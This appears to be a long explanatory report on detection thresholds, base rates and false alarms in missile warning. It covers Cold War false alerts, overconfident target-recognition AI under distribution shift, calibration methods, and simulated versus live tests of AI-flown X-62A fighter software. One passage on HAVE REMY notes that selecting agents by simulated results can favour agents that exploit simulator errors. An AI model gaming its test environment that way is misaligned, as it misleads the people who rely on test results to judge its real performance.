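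The following figures assume that the scores of missiles and harmless objects follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold detects 93% of missiles and causes alarms on 5.6% of harmless tracks, as in the example. Raising the threshold until only 1% of harmless tracks cause an alarm reduces detection to 77%. Raising it far enough to reach 50% precision in the sky with two missiles reduces detection to 49%. The earlier figure of 0.19% assumed that detection stayed at 93%, which would require a better detector, because a stricter threshold also lowers detection.

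Which point is best depends on what the two errors cost. Let M be the cost of a missed missile and A the cost of a false alarm, and let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that a certain track is a missile. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, because it does harm only if the track is harmless. Staying silent has an expected cost of pM. The alarm is the cheaper choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)A, that is, when

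p > A / (A + M)

If missing a missile is 100 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the system should raise an alarm whenever the estimated probability of a missile exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. Most of its alarms may then be false even though the threshold is right. Low precision therefore doesn't prove that the detector is bad or the threshold badly chosen. It may be acceptable if an alarm only makes an analyst look at a screen.

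The base rate comes in through p. Let L be the number of times likelier a given score is for a missile than for a harmless object. By Bayes' rule the odds after seeing the score are L × b/(1 − b), so the condition becomes

L > (A/M) × (1 − b)/b

An alarm requires stronger evidence when missiles are rarer. The table applies this to the bell curves above, using three invented base rates and again treating a missed missile as 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

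| Situation | Missiles among all tracks | L must exceed | Missiles reported | Harmless tracks reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 24% | 0.008% |
| The example above | 2 in 1,000 | 5 | 84% | 2% |
| Mass raid | 200 in 1,000 | 0.04 | 99.5% | 31% |

In peacetime, this detector would miss three out of four missiles at the threshold that minimises expected loss. This indicates that its evidence is too weak for such a low base rate, which changing the threshold cannot fix. The defenders need more observations of each track or another sensor. In a mass raid, the best threshold is so low that almost a third of harmless tracks cause an alarm.

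But the relative harm of misses and false alarms may change when the base rate does. In a raid, a false alarm may use up an interceptor that the crew needs for a real missile. If a miss is then only five times as bad as a false alarm, L must exceed 0.8, and the detector reports 95% of missiles and 7% of harmless tracks. It is also difficult to change the threshold at the right moment, because the first missiles of a surprise raid arrive while the peacetime setting is still in force, unless intelligence has given a warning.

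The right threshold depends as much on the action that follows an alarm as on the situation. If the system fires at the track, a false alarm may destroy an airliner. Suppose commanders judge that to be ten times worse than letting one missile through. The system should then fire only if p, the probability that the track is a missile, exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. One detector can therefore need several thresholds, with a low one for alerting an analyst and a much higher one for launching an interceptor.

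### False warnings, 1979 to 1983

Cold War missile-warning systems had the same base-rate problem, although they did not use machine learning. In 1960 an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon and generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Officers quickly understood that the report was false.

By 1979, US satellites were comparing infrared signals with signatures recorded from earlier Soviet missiles. Senators Hart and Goldwater explain that other phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch without overloading the system with irrelevant reports, a balance the senators called "a continuing problem". When a report needed evaluation, duty officers at four command posts held a conference call.

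From January 1979 to June 1980 they held 3,703 routine calls, some only because someone had repositioned or reconfigured a sensor. They held another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. No attack occurred in those 18 months, so all 147 were false as warnings of an attack. A better detector could have reduced their number, but their precision would still have been zero because the base rate of attacks was zero.

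Only four incidents in that period led to a *threat assessment conference*, the next level, which brought in senior officers. On 3 October 1979, a radar falsely reported a launch after detecting a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the early path of one suggested that it could hit the United States. The other two incidents, which were the most alarming, did not begin with a sensor.

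On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that evaluates missile warnings, showed a massive Soviet attack. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, found that someone had inadvertently fed test scenario data into the live warning computers. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president could command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses that the display looked like an all-out attack. The scenario was designed to look plausible, so operators could hardly have spotted the error by judging the attack's plausibility. Comparing the display with the sensors' own data was a much better check. NORAD later set up a separate test centre for $16 million so that nobody would need to test software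 on the live system.

At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200, according to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). The duty controller sent the crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first report, a display at the Pentagon showed 200 missiles from submarines.

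Air Force personnel told the Senate investigators that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. They had three reasons:

- The satellites and radars had detected no missiles.
- The numbers did not follow any sequence that a real launch would produce.
- The command posts were receiving significantly different reports of what should have been one attack.

Even so, 33 minutes passed between the first false display and the end of the alert, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific in the meantime.

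The cause was a faulty computer chip that cost less than half a dollar. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD then changed its software to recognise the error if it recurred. When it did, on 6 June during an attempt to reproduce it, the new software did not immediately identify it, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to President Carter.

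NORAD later gave the line check a separate format that contained no missile numbers. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. Measuring the sensors' false-alarm rate would not have revealed the fault, because the error arose after detection, in the equipment that passed on the results. A test of how often a whole warning system raises false alarms therefore has to include its communications.

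The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 began with a sensor. Shortly after midnight, a new satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, then another, and eventually five. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest that high clouds above a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. The designers had chosen to view the base at a grazing angle to keep out sunlight, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the base and the satellite could line up to produce such a reflection. Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess. Podvig, in *Russian Early-Warning System*, mentions a later official-sounding diagnosis that fits it, which was that the software could not cope properly with reflections of the sun.

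If the guess is right, different clouds caused the five reports one after another, but all five depended on the same alignment of sun and satellite. Together they were therefore only slightly stronger evidence of an attack than one would have been. A calculation that treated them as independent would have made an attack seem nearly certain.

The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false because he expected a real American attack to be massive, and the system had reported only five missiles. In terms of Bayes' rule, a report of five launches was much more likely to come from a fault than from an attack. His reasoning was sound given that expectation, but it would also have dismissed a small real attack. The following year the Soviet Union apparently assigned a satellite in a different orbit to watch the same missile fields, so that at least one of the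 two viewing angles would always be free of reflections.

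## Why do detectors fail in new conditions and stay confident?

The previous section's rule for raising an alarm depends on p, the probability that a track is a missile. In practice, software often takes p from the detector's score, which may be fairly accurate in the conditions that engineers tested and far off in others. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. It can be caused by fog, a new sensor, an unusual viewing angle or a type of missile that did not exist when training ended.

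### The Air Force test of 2021

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, who then helped to lead intelligence and surveillance at US Air Force headquarters, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well with data from a sensor that looked at an oblique angle for a single surface-to-surface missile. When it then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said.

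The low accuracy worried him less than the program's confidence, which was about 90%. He called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data the Air Force had supplied, not the algorithm.

The only public evidence is this spoken account, which Defense One dates only to Monday. A Defense Intelligence Agency photo caption, *Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, USAF Delivers Remarks at DoDIIS21* (2021), records him addressing an intelligence conference on Monday 6 December, which was probably the occasion. He did not describe the model or give the size of the test. If the test had used 20 images, five right answers would be consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 10% to almost 50%. The 25% could be the share of reports that were correct or the share of missiles that the program found. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody outside the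 project can tell which change caused the poor result. Simpson also did not say whether the missiles were in flight or on their launchers, so the case bears on air defence only indirectly.

Some retellings added errors. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* wrongly described the target as a surface-to-air missile. *Problemas en reconocimiento de blancos por parte de la inteligencia artificial*, from Argentina's defence university, UNDEF, presented the 90% as the program's accuracy in good conditions, but Simpson never gave a figure for that. In 2026 Air Force Times wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", although Simpson had described a change of sensor and angle in a test. The program was probably far from operational use. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023)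 found that the Air Force still had not bought any modern AI through its standard process for major programs, with the possible exception of classified ones.

### A score that only compares known classes

A program can be confident and wrong because of the way many classifiers calculate confidence. The network first computes a raw score z for each class it knows. A step called *softmax* then turns these scores into shares that add up to 1:

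share of class k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

Suppose a network is trained to recognise three classes and gives an image raw scores of 5 for "missile", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "empty ground". Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so "missile" gets a probability of 148/(148 + 7.4 + 2.7), or 94%. An unfamiliar image might match all three classes much less well and score 1, −2 and −3. The probability of "missile" is still 94%, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores.

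The 94% means that "missile" fits the image better than "truck" or "empty ground". It does not measure how closely the image resembles the training data, and the network has no "none of these" output. Detectors such as YOLO also compute an objectness score, but they learn it from the same training images, so it can be just as wrong on unfamiliar ones. Nobody has published what kind of network the Air Force program used, but any classifier of this type can fail in the way Simpson described.

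### Features that hold in one set of images

Training strengthens any feature that separates the classes in the training images, even one that has nothing to do with the target. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured this effect in MSTAR, the set of real radar images of military vehicles that Camus and colleagues used. Shaya removed the vehicle by blanking out the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128-pixel-wide image, then trained and tested a network on the remaining border. The network still identified which of ten vehicles had been in the image 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

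Such a feature stops working when the background changes. A newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, contains images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of terrain. A network trained on two simple scenes was right 97% of the time on other images of those scenes, but only 23% of the time in factory, urban and woodland scenes. When Shaya hid the background in both training and testing, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 31%. The background therefore accounted for some of the errors, but hiding it recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy.

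The viewing angle mattered as much. Shaya varied how steeply the radar looked down and kept the number of training images constant. Networks trained at a single angle were right 83 to 89% of the time at that angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. A change from an oblique to a near-vertical view could easily be that large, so the angle alone might explain the drop in accuracy in the Air Force test. The similarity between 26% and Simpson's 25% is presumably a coincidence, since the two tests used different targets and probably different numbers of classes.

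In another experiment, 30 of the vehicle types had training images at both 15° and 60°, and the other ten had them only at 15°. At 60°, the network identified those ten correctly 9% of the time, compared with 22% when no type had training images at that angle. It labelled almost 90% of their images as one of the other 30 types. Shaya suggests that the network had learned to associate the steep view with those 30 types. It recognised them with 69% accuracy, so a user could easily conclude that it worked at 60°. An air-defence classifier with a similar gap in its training data might label a new missile as a familiar aircraft. Shaya describes such errors as confident, but reports only accuracies and label counts, without confidence scores.

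### The size of the error in confidence

To measure calibration, testers sort a model's answers into groups with similar confidence, for example 80 to 90%, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers. The *expected calibration error* is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of the groups:

calibration error = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

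Here n_g is the number of answers in group g, and N is the total number of answers. Simpson's figures give a gap of 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, or 65 percentage points. A user who trusted the program's stated confidence would expect 10 wrong answers in 100 and get 75. The calibration error was at least as large as this gap, because the formula counts both overconfidence and underconfidence, while in the overall averages Simpson gave, one group's overconfidence can cancel another's underconfidence.

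In the earlier example, the system was to fire only if the probability of a missile exceeded 91%. An overconfident detector can assign probabilities above 91% to a set of tracks even when most of them are harmless.

### Why recalibration does not carry over

Engineers can often correct overconfidence after training. The most common method, *temperature scaling*, divides all the raw scores by one number T before the softmax step. With T = 2, the scores 5, 2 and 1 become 2.5, 1 and 0.5, and the missile's share falls from 94% to 74%. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Engineers choose the T that makes confidence best match the labels on data held out of training.

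The held-out data used to set the temperature, T, usually come from the same sensor and conditions as the training data. Suppose a program is right 90% of the time on held-out oblique views, with an average confidence of 94%. A T slightly above 1 corrects this overconfidence. But the same T barely lowers the program's confidence on near-vertical views, where it is right only 25% of the time. If the Air Force program used softmax and chose among three classes or fewer, no value of T could have brought its confidence down to 25%, because the probabilities add up to 1 and the largest must be at least a third.

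*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection across different domains, notes that temperature scaling assumes the validation data come from the same distribution as the data the detector will face, and that recalibrating without labels from the new conditions is difficult. A defender rarely has those labels when they are needed. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) proposes estimating the model's accuracy on the new, unlabelled data and adjusting its confidence to match, so the result can be no better than that estimate.

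Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues measured the effect on satellite and aerial images in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026). They trained a small classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders, most of them large pretrained networks, without changing the encoders. They then degraded the test images with simulated cloud and other disturbances. On two of the datasets, the calibration error of networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images rose from 2.3 points on clean images to 44 points under fairly heavy cloud. For networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, it rose from 2.4 to 25 points. Temperature scaling could not make up for the deterioration.

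Shaya also tested a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, and it relied on the background more than a network pretrained on photographs did. Pretraining on images from the right domain therefore does not guarantee that a network will cope with distribution shift.

### Thirty-two points wrong at sea

The closest evidence for a radar detector comes from real recordings of the sea off Yantai, China, with a cargo ship, two steel buoys and one simulated target. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained eight detectors, each on part of a single recording of about 65 seconds, and tested each on 70 other recordings from the same three days. Waves and clutter changed considerably over those days.

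A well-calibrated detector's average confidence equals its accuracy. On these recordings, the error rate implied by average confidence differed from the true error rate by about 32 percentage points, in an average that gave equal weight to recordings with low and high error rates. The implied error rate was usually too low, especially on the recordings where the detectors did worst. A detector for real use would train on much more than a minute of data and would probably have smaller errors of this kind.

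Zang and colleagues propose a better estimate of the error rate that also needs no labels. It compares the mix of classes in the detector's output with the mix in its training data. Suppose 10% of the training examples contained a target and the detector now reports a target in 40% of cells. If the true share is still 10%, the detector must be wrong in at least 30% of cells. One version of this method came within 4 percentage points of the true error rate, and another came within 2.

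The condition about the true share is a serious problem for air defence. In the previous section's example, missiles rose from 2 to 200 in every 1,000 tracks during a raid. A perfect detector would report that rise correctly, but the method would estimate that about 20% of the detector's answers were wrong. Real errors can also go unnoticed, because a detector that misses as many targets as it falsely reports leaves the mix unchanged. The method might suit a coastal radar that watches the same traffic every day, but a sudden attack breaks its main assumption.

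### More varied data, and several networks

Simpson's diagnosis suggests training on data from more angles and sensors, but real recordings of missiles are scarce. *Rethinking Generalizable Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) also identifies differences between sensors, viewing conditions and targets as limits on how well infrared detectors generalise.

The training images also need the right kind of variety. In Shaya's experiments, a network trained at 30° was right 71% of the time at 45°. When images from 15° replaced half of the training images, accuracy fell to 64%, because the network had fewer examples from the more useful angle. Adding angles might help if the total number of training images were larger, but Shaya did not test this.

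Synthetic images can supply missing views, with the limits described earlier. *Ivan-ISTD* (2025) generates infrared training images that imitate the target environment and reports better detection of small targets across several datasets. But better detection does not guarantee reliable confidence scores. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* warns that calibration can worsen even when a model's internal features are successfully matched to the new domain.

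Adding random noise to training images is a cruder way to vary them, but it worked surprisingly well in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), by Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues. The team, which includes US Navy and Air Force researchers, trained networks on 806 simulated radar images and tested them on real ones. Accuracy was between 11 and 26% without noise, and between 73 and 92% with so much noise that the training images looked like neither the original simulations nor real images. But the team chose the amount of noise by trying different values on the same real images, so the method still needed real data, and the accuracy figures with noise are somewhat too high.

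The noise did not make the networks dependable at another angle. Fifty networks, identical except for their random starting weights, averaged 54% on real images taken from about 30° above the horizontal, roughly twice the training angle. The worst scored 10.5% and the best almost 96%. The test had only 114 images and two kinds of vehicle, so the true spread may be smaller. Still, a developer who trained one network and tested it only at the original angle would not know how well it would do at the new one.

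An *ensemble* averages the outputs of several networks to make use of such differences. If five networks are each 90% confident but choose different classes, their average confidence in any one class is low, which is a warning that the prediction may be wrong. But if all five make the same mistake, the average stays at 90%. Networks with the same design and training data often share mistakes. Lehmann and colleagues found that ensembles, like temperature scaling, could not offset the effect of the degraded images. However, their ensembles shared one unchanged encoder, which limited how much the outputs could differ. Combining networks as different as Rainey's fifty might work better, but that study did not combine them.

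### Detecting unfamiliar input

A separate check can test whether an image resembles the training data. Rainey and colleagues based theirs on a network's internal description of each image, a list of 256 numbers. It measures the distance from a new image's list to the nearest list from a set of reference images, which were noisy simulated images like those used in training. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the check flags the new image as unfamiliar. The threshold is set so that about 1% of the reference images would exceed it.

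The check flagged every photograph of a household object and every image of pure noise, but it was much less useful for radar images of the right vehicles. The table shows the range across four of the networks.

| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, near the training angle | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, about 30° | 82–96% | 26–81% |

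The check flagged many of the simulated images as unfamiliar, yet the networks classified them well. On the real images near the training angle, the networks were more likely to misclassify flagged images. One network was right on 76% of unflagged images and 52% of flagged ones. Even so, 223 of its 417 errors were on unflagged images. Rainey and colleagues conclude that detecting unfamiliar input cannot replace measuring accuracy.

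Results from Lehmann and colleagues may explain part of the difficulty. In their tests, the internal descriptions from networks pretrained on satellite and aerial images changed less under disturbance than those from other networks, but lost just as much useful information, so a check that measures the size of the change would detect little. They also tried a classifier based on Gaussian processes, a statistical method whose uncertainty typically grows with distance from the training examples. It roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud, but tripled it on clean images.

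A check on an object detector's boxes can't examine a new kind of missile if the detector draws no box around it. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) shows that two standard measures of such checks do not count these misses, so a system may score well even when it misses unfamiliar objects altogether.

### Handing the case to a person

*Abstention* means that the system declines to answer and passes the case to a person. The simplest version abstains whenever confidence is below a threshold. This works if the model is less confident when it is wrong, but distribution shift can remove that difference. At the heaviest cloud level in the tests by Lehmann and colleagues, average accuracy was 15%, but confidence stayed so high that the system abstained on hardly any images.

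Shaya proposes a rule that does not use the detector's confidence. Operators know the angle at which their radar took an image, and developers know which angles the training data cover for each type of target. If the image's angle is far from those covered for a possible target, the image goes to an analyst. Shaya has not tested this rule, but it would have suited the Air Force case, where both the sensor and its angle were known. It works only for conditions that someone records, so it would not flag camouflage or a missile with an unfamiliar shape.

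Handing cases to analysts also takes time and people. A two-minute check would use almost half the time that a cruise missile is in view of the radar described in the first section. A change in conditions often affects many tracks at once. If fog made 1,000 new tracks unfamiliar in an hour, checking each for two minutes would keep 33 analysts fully occupied. A system that abstains therefore needs a plan for when it abstains on nearly every track.

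### When an opponent chooses the conditions

The sea off Yantai changed naturally, but in war an opponent has a reason to create the conditions in which a detector does badly, using decoys, camouflage, interference or new weapons. Past accuracy is an average over the conditions that happened to occur in testing. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time in nine conditions and 30% of the time in a tenth. Its accuracy averages 88.5% if all ten are equally common, but falls to 30% if an opponent can create the tenth condition every time.

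Existing systems perform much worse in some conditions than in others. Maven is an American system that finds targets in imagery and other intelligence. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The article gives no figure for analysts in those conditions, so it does not show how much of the loss was specific to the machine. In the same article, Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, says that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged.

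These examples concern targets on the ground. Deception in the air takes other forms but poses the same statistical problem. A test set of past attacks, however large, is a sample of what opponents did before they faced this detector. Testers can add deceptive cases, and defenders can cross-check with a different kind of sensor. But neither measure shows how often the next opponent will use a method the testers did not think of, and no one has tested what a 90% confidence score means against such a method.

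## What do simulated tests prove about a system in flight?

Defenders can rarely obtain an opponent's newest missile, so they test against a model of it in a simulator. The result then depends on the simulator as well as the system under test, and an error in the simulator can make a poor system look good.

### Testing the simulator

The US Department of Defense (DoD) requires three checks on simulations that support its decisions. In Instruction 5000.61, the current rule, DoD (2024) defines them as follows:

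- *Verification* determines whether the simulation matches its developer's description and specifications. If the specification gives a cruise missile a speed of 800 km/h, verification checks that the missile in the program flies at that speed.
- *Validation* determines how accurately the simulation represents the real world for a specific intended use. Here it would check whether real missiles of that type fly at 800 km/h, and whether they reflect as much radar energy as the simulated one.
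- *Accreditation* is the official certification that a simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. The record must identify who made that decision.

A program that perfectly follows a wrong specification passes verification but fails validation. A simulator's validity also depends on its use, so calling it "validated" means little without naming that use. A simulator with crude missile tracks may be good enough to teach a crew the steps at their consoles, but useless for estimating how many missiles the crew would stop.

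Under the instruction, the Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on how American simulations represent foreign forces and weapons, so the company that built a model of a foreign missile does not decide whether it is accurate. The agency still has to rely on whatever intelligence exists, which may be very little for a new weapon.

A second rule covers realistic tests of whether a system works when troops use it. DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual whose scope includes missile defence, makes the agency that runs these tests responsible for accrediting the simulations used in them. The agency must set its acceptance criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate. Nobody may validate a simulation with the data that developers used to create, fit or train it.

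The manual also lets testers use physical laws to extend live results to untested conditions, or validate parts of a model separately, but they must quantify the uncertainty. If no live data exist for some conditions, the agency may have to refuse accreditation for them.

### HAVE REMY

In 2025, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, a division of Lockheed Martin, on software that flies a fighter out of the path of a missile. They called the project HAVE REMY. The fullest public account comes from participants who spoke to the magazine Aerospace America.

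Lockheed Martin developed dozens of *agents*, programs that take in data about the situation and issue flight commands. It trained them in billions of simulated missions, according to its *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026). The engineers kept the early simulations simple and used *domain randomisation*. This technique changes the simulated world from run to run, for instance by varying the aircraft's weight, its drag, or the delay between a command and the response. An agent that relies on one exact set of values fails in many runs, so training favours agents that cope with the whole range. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, said the hope was that the real world would fall within the variations the agents had practised on.

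*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a case where simulated results carried over to flight, with one exception. The researchers trained a controller for an interceptor aircraft with up to 30% randomisation, which made it robust to differences between the simulated and real aircraft. The controller also kept swinging the aircraft's nose from side to side, an odd behaviour that appeared in the simulator before anyone saw it in flight.

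The exception was an input that told the controller how much time had passed since the engagement began. In real flights, the controller ran continuously while a person switched its authority over the aircraft on and off. The elapsed time soon exceeded every value used in training, and the controller behaved unpredictably until the researchers removed the input. Varying weight or drag more in the simulation would not have exposed this problem, because the error was in how the simulation represented people's use of the controller.

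In HAVE REMY, the agents with the best results moved on to more detailed simulations. In the last of these, students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the agents perform the manoeuvres planned for the real flights. Selecting agents by their results favours those that exploit an error in the simulator as well as those that fly well. A more detailed simulator exposes agents that exploited an error in the simpler one, but not those that exploited an error both simulators share, such as a wrong model of the missile.

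At least five agents then flew the X-62A, the modified F-16 mentioned in the first section, on about six live flights in the autumn of 2025. A crew of two took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent kept control until it dodged the missile, the missile hit, or the aircraft exceeded a safety limit. The crew then took over and set up the next run or landed.

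Lockheed Martin counts more than 100 test points. Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles* reports that the agents pulled just under 6 g, right at the aircraft's limit.

The agents mostly flew as the team expected. Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said they sometimes made moves he did not recognise as traditional evasion techniques. Wang recalled that an agent once turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which left the crew floating out of their seats. These flights could not show whether such a manoeuvre was a useful discovery or worked only because of an error in the model of the missile.

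### A missile that no sensor saw

Press reports differ on what the software did at the start of a run. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* reports that the pilots received a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile, and then that "the onboard AI detected the missile". Army Recognition says the software "sensed the threat cue" of a simulated launch. Autonomy Global says the team wanted to know whether the agent could detect an incoming threat.

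Wu told Aerospace America that the agent responded "to the simulated missile in the Live Virtual [Constructive] environment", the kind of mixed set-up described in the first section. No missile was in the air, so no sensor can have detected one. The computer generated the missile and passed information about it to the agent. OJ Sanchez, who then headed Skunk Works, similarly told Defense One that the "missile signal or warning came in" and the aircraft responded.

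Consistent with this reading, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written some months before the flights, notes that the X-62A "does not integrate real world sensors".

Because the aircraft, the air and the forces on the crew were real, the flights could show whether an agent trained in a simulator could control an F-16 near its limits, with real delays and turbulence. Wang, Wu and a Lockheed manager, Matthew Beard, all said that this was the purpose and that the method succeeded. The project was not meant to show that the agents could dodge every missile, and in some scenarios evasion was impossible. Their claim of success is credible within those limits, but all three took part in the project, and no published figures compare each flight with its simulation.

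Like any test with a computer-generated threat, the flights provide no evidence about the warning sensor. They also can't show whether a real missile would have missed, because a computer model determined the outcome. Public accounts don't specify how much information about the missile the agent received. If it received the missile's exact position and speed, it had far better information than a real warning receiver is likely to provide.

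The number of aircraft that would survive depends partly on how often their sensors give a good warning. Suppose an agent evades 90% of missiles when it gets a good warning, and a real sensor gives one for 70% of missiles. If an aircraft without a good warning is always hit, it survives 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of attacks. A test like HAVE REMY can help to estimate the 90% if its model of the missile is accurate, but it does not measure the 70%.

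Simulating the missile was still sensible. Nobody would fire a live missile at a crewed aircraft for a test, and engineers usually try to change one thing at a time. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that test aircraft of this kind typically use simulated sensor inputs for that reason. If an agent flew badly in a real aircraft with a real sensor, the team would have to work out which one caused the problem.

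The X-62A had flown against computer-generated opponents before. It made 12 flights under two research programmes between 1 and 16 December 2022 (The Aviationist, 2026). DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that ran one of the programmes, reported no major issues but some differences from the simulated results, which it described as normal when a test moves from the simulator to the air (DARPA, 2023).

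### HAVE HEAT

In April 2026 the same aircraft intercepted a real target, a small jet trainer called the T-38. For this project, named HAVE HEAT, it carried Lockheed's Legion Pod, a sensor that finds other aircraft by their heat and emits no signal of its own. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. An intercept here meant flying into a tactical position relative to the T-38.

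According to Lockheed Martin, the pod tracked the T-38 and sent the data to an AI agent, which flew the X-62A. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* describes the same roles. The Air Force's own statement, by Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, is less specific about detection. It says the agents took in live infrared data and directed the aircraft.

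Other accounts describe a larger role for the AI. TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI 'Brain'* says the AI spotted and tracked other aircraft. In *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, Kohler, the test wing's chief spokesman, says the aircraft's AI locked onto the targets itself, a task human operators had done in tests in 2024.

These accounts are compatible if "locking on" means choosing one of the tracks a sensor provides. Most likely, the pod detected the T-38 and produced the track, and the agent selected that track and flew the intercept. None of the accounts describes an agent that searches raw infrared images for a target. TWZ notes that the pod was already in service on crewed fighters, so its ability to detect aircraft was not new.

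Flying on live sensor data, which are noisy and may have gaps, was new for the X-62A. In an earlier mock dogfight, the X-62A and its F-16 opponent exchanged data throughout, according to TWZ. The agent therefore presumably had much better data on its opponent's position than a sensor alone would have provided.

| | HAVE REMY | HAVE HEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft under AI control | Real X-62A | Real X-62A |
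| Opponent | Simulated missile | Real T-38 |
| Source of data on the opponent | Computer | Infrared pod |
| Reported number of runs | Over 100 test points, about six flights | 27 intercepts, eight flights |
| Reported number of failures | None given | None given |

HAVE HEAT is better evidence than HAVE REMY about the link between a sensor and an agent. However, it tested intercepting an aircraft, not evading a missile. An approaching missile is smaller and faster than an aircraft, and is visible for a shorter time. The public accounts also omit how hard the T-38 tried to get away, what else was in the sky, and whether the agent ever followed a false track.

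### What 27 successes can prove

If 27 intercepts all succeed, the observed success rate is 100%, but the true rate may be lower. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all 27 succeed is p multiplied by itself 27 times, or p^27. Statisticians commonly look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/27) = 0.895

A system with a true success rate below 89.5% would complete 27 intercepts in a row less than 5% of the time. After such a run, testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least about 89.5%. A system that fails one attempt in ten could still produce this result.

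If a system has no failures in n trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. A system that fails with probability f has a (1 − f)^n chance of no failures in n trials, which for small f is close to e^(−nf), and this equals 5% when nf is about 3. With 27 trials the bound is about 11%, close to the exact 10.5%. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and below 0.1% about 3,000. No test programme will fly a crewed jet that many times to check one piece of software.

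The calculation also requires the number of attempts in HAVE HEAT, but Lockheed Martin has made only the number of intercepts public. If the agent made 27 intercepts in 30 attempts, the observed rate would be 90% and the lower bound would drop to 76%.

The 27 intercepts were probably not independent either, because those on the same flight shared the weather, the crew and the condition of the sensor. If all the intercepts on a flight always succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only eight independent trials, and the lower bound would be 69%. The evidence is equivalent to somewhere between eight and 27 independent trials.

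*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports a test of software that keeps the X-62A within set safety limits. In September 2024, the software passed all 14 test points while a pilot deliberately tried to break those limits. If these count as 14 independent trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 19%. But the formula behind that figure treats the trials as a random sample of future use, so it doesn't account for the fact that 14 attempts to make a system fail can reveal more than 14 ordinary flights.

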